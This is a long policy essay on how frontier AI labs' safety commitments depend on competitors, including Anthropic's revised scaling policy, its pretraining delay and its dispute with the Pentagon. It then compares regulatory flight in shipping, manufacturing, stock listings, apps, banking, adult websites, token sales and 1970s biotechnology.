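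Anthropic had to treat a new model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. If the required protections weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

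The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve that had published a framework before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

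The signatories missing from METR's list include IBM, Samsung, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot hadn't signed. So the leading American labs published what they had promised, but a lab gives up much less by publishing a framework than by obeying one that requires it to stop.

### What the labs promise now

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The provision requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the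 rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. The duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because OpenAI would break its own rule if it quietly lowered its standards in response to a rival. The last condition, that OpenAI remain stricter than the rival, offers less protection because a lab can be stricter than a very careless rival and still be careless.

Google DeepMind (2024) named "critical capability levels" in areas such as biosecurity and cyberattacks, and set protections for each. If a model approached a level before its protections were ready, the company would pause development or release, or add other precautions. In the second version, published in February 2025, Google warned that its own adoption of the protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) presented its security levels as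 the minimum that the whole field should apply.

Google argued that some protections do little good unless every relevant developer has them. If one lab guards its weights perfectly and a rival leaves an equally capable model exposed, thieves will go to the rival. The argument is fair as it applies to theft, but Google set no test for deciding when rivals had done too little. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, still describes the security levels as recommended.

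Anthropic changed the most. Until February 2026 it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, although some of its employees had described the policy to outsiders as binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. What it promises depends on its rivals:

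| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
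| Close rivals have weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop in the situation in the last row, where keeping it would set the company back the most. It has also changed the burden of proof. Under the old policy, doubt about a model's abilities triggered stricter safeguards. The new promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. It admits that it will often lack the information to judge them, so its default is to continue development if other labs keep their safety work secret.

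These clauses could soon matter. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

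### Did rivals cause the change?

Anthropic openly blamed competition. According to Semafor, one of its executives told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". The policy itself gives a fuller argument, that if a careful developer paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

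But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It loosened its promise because it expected rivals to fall short, although their earlier behaviour had been fairly encouraging. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and some companies later added bioweapons filters similar to Anthropic's.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. And some protections planned for future models might be impossible for any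 company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

A lab with no rivals would face the same technical problems, but it could wait until someone solved them. Waiting is harder with competitors, so competition probably contributed to the change even though no rival had yet forced it. Anthropic kept the part of the old policy that it could meet at what it calls a reasonable cost. It put its ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025 and promises to maintain or improve them whatever other labs do. But that same month it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the few employees capable of it didn't add much to the risk.

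Anthropic's critics see a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the company abandoned several commitments, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Rivals now have less reason to believe the next promise to stop, and such a promise can encourage them to hold back only if they believe it.

The argument that one more lax lab adds little risk is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model without safeguards, so a second equally capable one adds little risk. But each lab adds its own risk of losing control of a model. Suppose a lax lab has a 2% chance of causing a disaster by losing control, and a strict lab has almost none. If one of two labs is lax, the risk is about 2%. If the second lab relaxes as well, the risk rises to nearly 4%, so the second lab can't justify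 relaxing on the grounds that the first already has.

If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to existing risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. These requirements make the decision more visible, but both approving bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

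Legal duties still apply when a rival misbehaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's obligations under laws such as the EU's AI Act and is separate from its voluntary framework. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance. A lab that weakens its voluntary promises must therefore still meet a legal minimum, although laws that let developers write their own frameworks may set that minimum quite low.

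### Slowing down alone

Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, although its policy didn't require it to. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that pretraining had been moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would be longer if progress was unsatisfactory.

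Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models too. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

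In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, for example, the delay could use up half its lead. Yet the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, especially less than two weeks after a stock market debut.

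Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate was a postponement of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

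The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept applying it, because each delayed model also delays the next. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the same forecasting model, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

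Longer waits would delay superintelligence more, but not in proportion. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

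These estimates measure only lost speed. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company used it well. If 100 people spent those six weeks on safety, they would do more than 11 years of one person's work. The benefit would depend on what they achieved, which a forecast of capabilities can't measure.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with might be able to check, because these independent experts are meant to have roughly the same access as employees.

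Anthropic has not written these steps into its policy either. It still listed the July version as current on 2 December, and Amodei says only that the company hopes to formalise the steps over time. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". So Anthropic will accept a limited delay that rivals haven't matched, but it hasn't promised to fall behind them.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow frontier AI development as a whole.

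Amodei argues that competition can also raise safety standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. If so, a lab gains something by keeping its commitments even when others haven't matched them. But the evidence is one chief executive's account, and a practice that helps with recruitment is probably less of a sacrifice than a long pause.

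### When the customer leaves

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested a different kind of commitment, a ban on particular uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers allow any lawful use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

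Amodei refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on US systems. The designation threatened much more than one contract, because it could stop military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

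Rivals were ready to take over. xAI had already agreed to allow any lawful use of its models on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. It accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Those limits relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic had wanted bans that applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after criticism.

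Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order, which left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued. Even if the courts remove the label as unlawful, they can't make the Pentagon buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

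Here the customer left rather than the developer, but the effect on safety may be similar. Suppose the military has 1,000 uses for an AI model, and Anthropic's terms would prevent 20 of them. If the Pentagon moves all its work to a supplier that allows everything lawful, those 20 uses can go ahead, just as they could if Anthropic had dropped its terms or left the market. Anthropic also loses any influence over the other 980. The details of OpenAI's contract matter because the harm is smaller if the new supplier has similar limits and enforces them.

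The outcome also depends on how good the alternatives are. The Pentagon would have had more reason to accept the two bans if Claude had been far better than any rival's model. It could not have avoided the bans by switching to another capable supplier if every one of them had insisted on the same bans.

In the dispute, Anthropic, a leading lab, kept a safety term that its rivals hadn't fully matched, despite serious consequences. The dispute came to a head in the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Differences between the two commitments may explain why it kept one and dropped the other. The two bans had clear requirements, and Anthropic could keep them by refusing one customer. A pause would have affected its whole business, and the company could no longer tell with confidence when its own thresholds required one.

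## Which firms leave when other industries tighten their rules?

The main laws on frontier AI are less than two years old, but governments have regulated ships, factories and banks for much longer. Researchers have compared how firms in these and other industries behaved before and after the rules tightened. Sometimes the small firms left, sometimes the large ones did, and sometimes hardly any firm left but customers moved to competitors the rule didn't cover.

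Much of the variation in which firms leave comes from the fixed cost of complying and how much business a firm can keep after it leaves.

### When moving takes only paperwork

A merchant ship follows the law of the country where its owner registers it, and flies that country's flag. *UNCTAD: The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* explains that some countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships with few nationality requirements. A Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia and use it to carry cargo between China and Germany without the ship ever visiting Liberia.

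More than half of the world's shipping capacity sails under open flags. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, puts the world fleet at 2.5 billion deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) in January 2026. Liberia had 447 million, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45% of the total. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from a German shipping research institute, puts the ten largest open flags at 55% of merchant tonnage.

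Shipowners of every size, including the largest, have moved ships to foreign flags. Greek companies own 397 million deadweight tons of shipping, more than those of any other country, yet ISL counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag and about 5,400 under Liberia's. A ship can visit the same ports under either flag, so A is close to R in the condition for staying, and a large owner has no more reason to stay than a small one.

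These figures don't show that safety rules drove the owners away. Open registries also offer low taxes and let owners hire cheaper foreign crews. Both advantages would attract owners even if every country had the same safety rules.

Changing flag also doesn't free a ship from inspection. Under a system called port state control, ports inspect foreign ships whatever flag they fly, and can hold a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. Countries in the same region share inspection results and use them to rank flags. The Paris MoU, an agreement among mostly European countries, puts flags on a white, grey or black list. Ships under badly ranked flags are likely to be inspected more often, so a lax flag can delay an owner's ships and cost the owner money.

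A registry therefore has a reason to be strict, even if it competes for foreign ships. Lloyd's List reported that Panama, then on the Paris grey list, had set age limits and expelled ships belonging to the "shadow fleet", which carries oil in breach of sanctions. Panama also tightened its registration checks and targeted risky ships before they reached Paris MoU ports. It has since returned to the white list, according to The Maritime Executive. Its registry lost about 5% of its tonnage over this period but kept roughly 15% of the world market. Panama had expelled some of the lost ships itself, so the tonnage that left to avoid stricter rules was probably smaller.

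Other large open registries also have fairly good records. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, which include port inspection results. The table comes from the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners and so isn't neutral. Still, it suggests that most owners who changed flag were not looking for the weakest safety rules.

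A smaller group of shipowners does seem to look for looser rules. As sanctions and regulation tightened, repeated switching between flags became more common and the shadow fleet grew. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that the UN's shipping agency is working on guidelines for registering ships, partly to deal with fraudulent registrations.

The EU's AI Act applies the same principle to foreign developers. But it is much harder for an outsider to find out how a foreign developer trained and tested a model than for an inspector to board a ship and look at the engine.

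Start-ups that raise money by selling digital tokens can move almost as easily as shipowners. In July 2017 the US securities regulator, the SEC, concluded that tokens sold by The DAO, an online investment fund, were securities. The same reasoning could bring many other token sales under much stricter rules. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted token sales in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021 to see whether issuers moved.

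| | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Token sales in Europe | 109 | 1,008 |
| Token sales elsewhere | 145 | 1,014 |
| Europe's share | 43% | 50% |

Sharma and colleagues estimate that Europe gained 13.9 sales a month relative to other regions. The figure falls to 5.7 if they leave out places known for trying to attract the industry, such as Switzerland and Malta.

The larger estimate probably exaggerates the shift. Token sales boomed worldwide, and because Europe already had by far the most, it would have gained more sales than any other region even if nobody had moved. Monthly sales outside Europe grew about 5.4-fold. At that rate, Europe's would have risen from 2.6 to 14.1 a month. They rose to 18.7, only about 4.6 more. Sharma and colleagues still find a relative increase in Europe when they use methods based on proportional growth.

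It is also unclear whether the extra sales came from the United States. When Sharma and colleagues applied their main method to North America, they found a small relative gain of about 1.3 sales a month, not a loss. A boom would inflate that number too, so some American issuers may well have left despite the gain. Sharma and colleagues avoid strong claims about cause.

The issuers that chose Europe were probably not the biggest. The median European sale raised $5.2 million before the SEC's report and $3.5 million afterwards, while the median elsewhere rose from $2.8 million to $4.8 million. But the amount raised is unknown for about 38% of the projects, and the recorded location may be only a legal address.

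### When moving means building factories

Moving a factory takes more than paperwork, so we should expect fewer manufacturers to leave. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 provide an unusually good test because their rules vary by county. Each year the government identifies counties where the air breaks federal limits. Polluting plants in those counties have to install expensive equipment, while existing plants in cleaner counties are almost unregulated. Researchers can therefore compare firms in the same industry under different rules, or follow one firm as the rules for its plants change.

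Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, studied American multinationals between 1966 and 1999 and found that environmental regulation at home made them expand abroad. Their production in other countries grew by 9% as a result, and the assets they held there by 5.3%.

In a typical case in the working paper, Hanna (2006), about 6% of a firm's US plants in an industry came under the strict rules. Each percentage point added $329,000 to the firm's foreign assets in that industry, or just under 0.9%, so 6 points added about 5.3%. The total increase was real but small, equal to about 0.6% of the multinationals' US assets in polluting industries.

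Large firms accounted for most of the increase in foreign production. This is the clearest evidence from another industry that stricter rules can push strong firms abroad more than weak ones. But the regulation had no measurable effect on whether a firm started a new foreign investment or on how many countries it invested in. Hanna suggests that firms mostly increased production at foreign plants they already had. Large firms may therefore have responded more because they had spare capacity abroad and could expand production without paying to build new factories.

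The firms also didn't favour developing countries, where environmental laws are usually weaker. If they had mainly wanted the weakest rules, they would probably have expanded there first. They may have cared more about skilled workers or nearby customers.

Hanna's estimate could understate or overstate how firms would respond to other rules. A firm could escape the strict rules by moving to a cleaner American county. A uniform national rule would remove that option, so it might push more production abroad. But the data include only firms that manufactured abroad at some point in the period, and a firm with no foreign business would probably respond less.

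Hanna's estimate of the effect was more than twice as large when she compared different firms with one another as when she followed the same firms over time. Large firms, for example, may be more likely both to own a regulated plant and to invest abroad, which would make the effect of regulation look larger than it is. The same mistake is easy to make with AI companies. Meta has withheld more products from Europe than its rivals have, but it differs from them in many ways besides the rules it faces.

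Other research on pollution rules has found less movement. *Environmental Compliance Costs and Foreign Direct Investment Inflows to U.S. States* examined foreign investment in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that compliance costs deterred it only slightly in the industries that pollute most. Hanna also cites two studies in which foreign investors tended to choose places with strict environmental rules. Prosperous places often have both strict rules and good infrastructure, which could explain that preference.

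The results differ partly because the firms faced different choices. A foreign company choosing which American state to build in has usually already decided to be in the United States. The multinationals Hanna studied could expand in another country instead, often at a plant they already owned.

Another reason is that some industries can hardly move. Hanna cites Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) for the point that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs tend to be the least mobile. Cement works are an example, because cement is so heavy and cheap that it is rarely worth shipping far. If costly rules fall mainly on immobile industries, a study that compares dirty industries with clean ones will find little relocation, even though the same rules might drive out a more mobile industry.

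Frontier AI is somewhere in between. A data centre is as hard to move as a factory, but a company that already has data centres in several countries can shift some of its work between them.

### When only large firms can afford to comply

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It imposed stricter governance rules on companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign ones. A foreign company that disliked them could list in London instead.

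Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, studied 1,021 foreign listings in the two countries between 1995 and 2006. They modeled how companies chose between the exchanges, using factors such as size, industry, home country and market conditions, then tested whether similar companies chose differently after the Act.

A simple count of listings would have been misleading. Foreign listings fell on both major US exchanges after the Act, but they also fell on London's Main Market, where the Act didn't apply. Meanwhile, monthly foreign listings on AIM, London's market for smaller companies, rose by nearly 775%. Part of that rise was unrelated to American law, since AIM was attracting more British companies too.

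After adjusting for such changes, Piotroski and Srinivasan found that large foreign companies were as likely to list in the United States as before. Small companies choosing between AIM and the US exchange Nasdaq became about 28% less likely to list in the United States. We should expect this pattern from a high fixed cost.

Piotroski and Srinivasan also used companies' listing choices before the Act to predict where later companies would list. Companies worth $36.5 billion in total listed in London although the model predicted they would list in the United States. They were smaller and less profitable than the companies that did list in the United States. But companies worth $24.6 billion listed in the United States when the model predicted London. These were larger and more profitable than the average London listing, and nearly all came from emerging economies.

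So the stricter rules may have attracted some strong companies. Investors may distrust a company from a country with weak courts, however good it is, and accepting American rules gives them a reason to trust it. Lerner and Tirole's model of certifiers works similarly. In AI, a capable Chinese developer that wants to sell to European hospitals or governments might gain more from passing strict checks than a lab those customers already trust.

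The study covers companies choosing where to list, so it doesn't measure how many existing listings the Act drove out. It also misses any company that gave up on listing abroad. If many large companies did that, the finding that large companies were unaffected would understate the Act's effect on them.

Little-used apps also disappeared from Google's Play Store around May 2018, when the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around that time, but these had accounted for only about 3.3% of use.

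Many of the apps that disappeared seem to have been neglected already, since they had been updated much less often than those that survived. Apps that asked for sensitive information were also more likely to go. In the first quarter, 29.7% of them disappeared, compared with 15.6% of the rest. Most people would hardly have noticed the loss, and some of the apps may have been the ones the law was meant to remove.

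More worryingly, the number of new apps launched fell by 47.2%, and the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%. The law seems to have prevented nearly as large a share of future successes as of new apps overall, which suggests that developers could not reliably tell in advance which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, although that figure depends heavily on their model of demand and leaves out the value of better privacy.

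A count of departures would not include apps that were never launched. Even if every current leader stayed in the market, a rule could still prevent a future one from getting started.

However, it is uncertain how much of this the GDPR caused. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in six non-EU countries. Janßen and colleagues argue that the law affected developers everywhere, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Something unrelated to the law that removed apps worldwide could also have produced this pattern. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that, without a control group, the study had probably overestimated the exits caused by the law.

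Google's own removal of apps, rather than the GDPR, could explain the spike in exits. Janßen and colleagues answer that Google's known campaigns against privacy-intrusive apps came long before or long after the spike. They also show that launches of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's policies can't explain. This drop is good support for their result on new apps, but it doesn't settle how many exits the GDPR caused.

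Rules on frontier AI usually reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as California's SB 53 does through its revenue threshold. The exemption helps a start-up only while it stays small, so a developer that expects to cross the threshold just as it becomes competitive may consider the future cost from the start.

### When customers can switch to a competitor outside the rule

A stricter rule can lose some of its effect even if every regulated firm stays. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's financial regulator set each bank its own minimum level of capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The minimums ranged from 8% to 23% of assets weighted by risk. They applied to British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' local branches, because regulators in their home countries supervised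 those, usually with a minimum of 8%.

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) uses data from 1998 to 2007 to study what happened when these requirements rose. The regulator based its decisions mainly on a bank's organisation and systems, not on how fast it was lending, so it is easier to attribute a later change in lending to the requirement.

The regulated banks lent less after their requirements rose, and the foreign branches lent more. When regulated banks cut their lending growth by one percentage point, branches serving the same parts of the economy increased theirs by about three. But the branches were much smaller. An average branch lent £0.63 billion a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for an average regulated bank. There were 173 branches and 104 regulated banks, so the leakage was roughly

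3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

Foreign branches therefore replaced about a third of the lost lending, with estimates of this leakage ranging from 30% to 36% across six versions of the analysis. Total leakage may be higher, because companies could also borrow directly from banks abroad or sell bonds, and Aiyar and colleagues didn't measure either. They argue that local branches were probably the main route, since banks need local knowledge to lend to most companies.

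So the borrowers left, rather than the banks. The largest quarter of the regulated banks didn't clearly respond differently from the rest, although Aiyar and colleagues report that size mattered in some of their later work. Other regulated banks didn't take over the lost business, but the foreign branches could because they were already in the UK and had lower requirements.

Regulators have since addressed part of this problem through the international banking rules known as Basel III, under which countries can apply one another's temporary increases in capital requirements. If the UK raises its requirement for loans made there, for example, the French regulator applies the increase to French banks' British loans. A borrower then gains much less by switching to a French branch. This requires regulators to cooperate, but not to have identical rules at home.

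Leakage was much worse when American states began requiring adult websites to check visitors' ages. Since 2023, 25 states have passed such laws. Several prominent sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in those states, while many of their competitors ignored the laws.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed individual people's browsing to see where they went. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions, they found:

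| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued through a VPN, which hides a user's location | 30 |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

Total viewing fell by only about 10%. In the table, the sites that blocked these states had 50 of the original 100 hours, and 30 of those continued through VPNs, so these sites kept about 60% of their viewing time after officially leaving the market. That helps explain why a large site would leave, though revenue may have fallen further than viewing time, since advertisers might pay less for visitors whose location they don't know.

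An earlier study of internet searches found a similar pattern. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared states that passed these laws with a weighted combination of other states that had behaved similarly beforehand. According to its abstract, three months after the laws passed, searches had fallen by 51% for the main complying site and risen by 48.1% for the main non-complying site and by 23.6% for VPNs. These percentages have different starting points, so they don't show how many people switched, and not every search leads to a visit. But the browsing data confirm that many people got around the restrictions.

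In this case the most prominent firms left and the less scrupulous ones stayed. Pornhub's size gave it little protection, because the main cost of complying probably rose with the number of visitors. Each visitor had to prove their age, and many would presumably have gone to a site that didn't require it.

This was worse because the rules weren't effectively enforced against competitors. If sites that didn't comply had also faced a serious risk of fines or blocking, fewer visitors could have switched to them, and a large site would have lost less by checking ages. States would still have had to deal with VPNs, which accounted for three times as many hours as switching did.

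### Which industry is most like frontier AI?

The table compares the cases by what made leaving more or less attractive. The descriptions of mobility, cost and value are rough judgements, because the studies don't measure them on a common scale.

| Case | How easy it was to move | Fixed cost of complying | Value of the market to those deciding | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship registration | Very easy | Moderate | Low, since ships keep access to ports | Owners of all sizes |
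| US factories | Hard without a plant abroad | High | High | Mostly large multinationals, which shifted a little production |
| UK bank lending | Easy for borrowers | Low, since most costs rise with lending | High | Borrowers, while the banks stayed |
| US stock listings | Easy for new listings | High for small companies | High, especially for companies that need investors' trust | Small companies |
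| Mobile apps | Easy to withdraw | High for an app with few users | Low for most apps that left | Little-used apps, and many that never launched |
| Adult websites | Easy, since many visitors follow | Probably low, but checks drive visitors away | Moderate | The most prominent sites |
| Token sales | Very easy | High for a start-up | Low, since buyers are worldwide | Some new projects, probably smaller ones |

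Frontier AI is most like the stock-listing case, as long as the law covers everyone who sells in a large market and mainly requires documents, tests and reports. A leading lab can easily afford these and would lose valuable customers by leaving. That fits what has happened so far in the EU and California. But a company with listed shares benefits directly when strict rules reassure its investors, while much of the benefit of AI safety goes to people who never buy the product. A lab may therefore have less reason to welcome strict rules than a large company from an emerging economy had.

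The right comparison depends on the type of rule. If a law delayed every new model by several months, or forced developers to refuse requests from paying customers, much of the cost would grow with revenue. Leading labs would then be more like the adult websites, especially if their rivals could ignore the law and keep selling. A rule that applied only to training in one country would be more like the pollution rules, and labs with data centres abroad could move their training most easily.

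Most of these industries faced rules on production, sales or financing. Only a few of the rules, such as those for biotechnology, restricted research itself.

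## Did leading biotechnology firms and scientists move when research rules tightened?

Biotechnology resembles frontier AI more closely than shipping or banking does. A small number of highly trained people do the most important work, and they can often do it elsewhere. Governments also wrote many of the rules before anyone knew how serious the dangers were. Some leading scientists and firms moved, and memoirs and company papers record some of their reasons.

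### A city stops the research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the altered bacteria could spread disease. In July 1974, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a group of leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance genes or link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, which are small loops of bacterial DNA.

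Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss how recombinant DNA research could go ahead safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, based its June 1976 guidelines largely on those discussions. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, but didn't bind private companies.

When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked whether it belonged in such a crowded city. In the summer of 1976 the city council suspended recombinant DNA work for three months, and it later extended the moratorium. A review board of residents heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to *Testing ‘God’s Law’* in The Harvard Crimson. In February 1977 the council banned P4 work and set up a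 city committee to oversee the rest. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the city's health commissioner knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions.

At least one leading scientist, Maniatis, left because of Cambridge's moratorium. *On the road from classical to modern molecular biology* (Maniatis, 2012) describes how the moratorium stopped a Harvard team from copying genes in bacteria. The team moved the work to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, which allowed it, and produced the first full-length copies of a mammalian gene there. According to Harvard MCB's *100 Years Biochemical Sciences Tutorial*, Maniatis was reluctant to go on to a post at Caltech until news came that Cambridge had extended its moratorium.

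But the ban wasn't the only obstacle. The Lasker Foundation's *Following a different track* explains that Harvard still lacked a suitable containment laboratory after the moratorium ended, whereas Caltech had one. Maniatis later returned to Harvard.

Other scientists stayed but moved some experiments abroad or couldn't do them. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared that Cambridge's rules would cause delays, cloned genes at Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare. David Baltimore of MIT complained that the city forbade work the NIH allowed, but MIT already had a P3 laboratory where other work could continue. A count of scientists who changed jobs would miss both Gilbert's experiments abroad and the ones Baltimore couldn't do.

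### Did strict rules attract companies?

Greater Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and some researchers give Cambridge's strict rules part of the credit. *An Analysis of the Role of Government in the Locational Decisions* (Sable, 2007) argues that the rules gave companies certainty. A company could sign a 15-year lease in Cambridge knowing what the city required, while a town without rules might introduce them at any time.

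Sable relied heavily on interviews held some 25 years after the first companies arrived. Most were with people connected to the industry in Cambridge, so they would have missed firms that the rules had put off. Documents from the time are better evidence, and Scheffler found some from Biogen, which scientists had founded in Geneva in 1978.

Biogen exaggerated its willingness to go elsewhere when it approached Cambridge in 1980. It described the city as "only a preference", and one executive hinted to McKibben (1980, *The Gene-Splicers Return*) that the company would leave if the council caused trouble. But in its internal papers, Biogen described being near MIT or Harvard as "of key importance", and its only plausible fallback was ten minutes' drive away.

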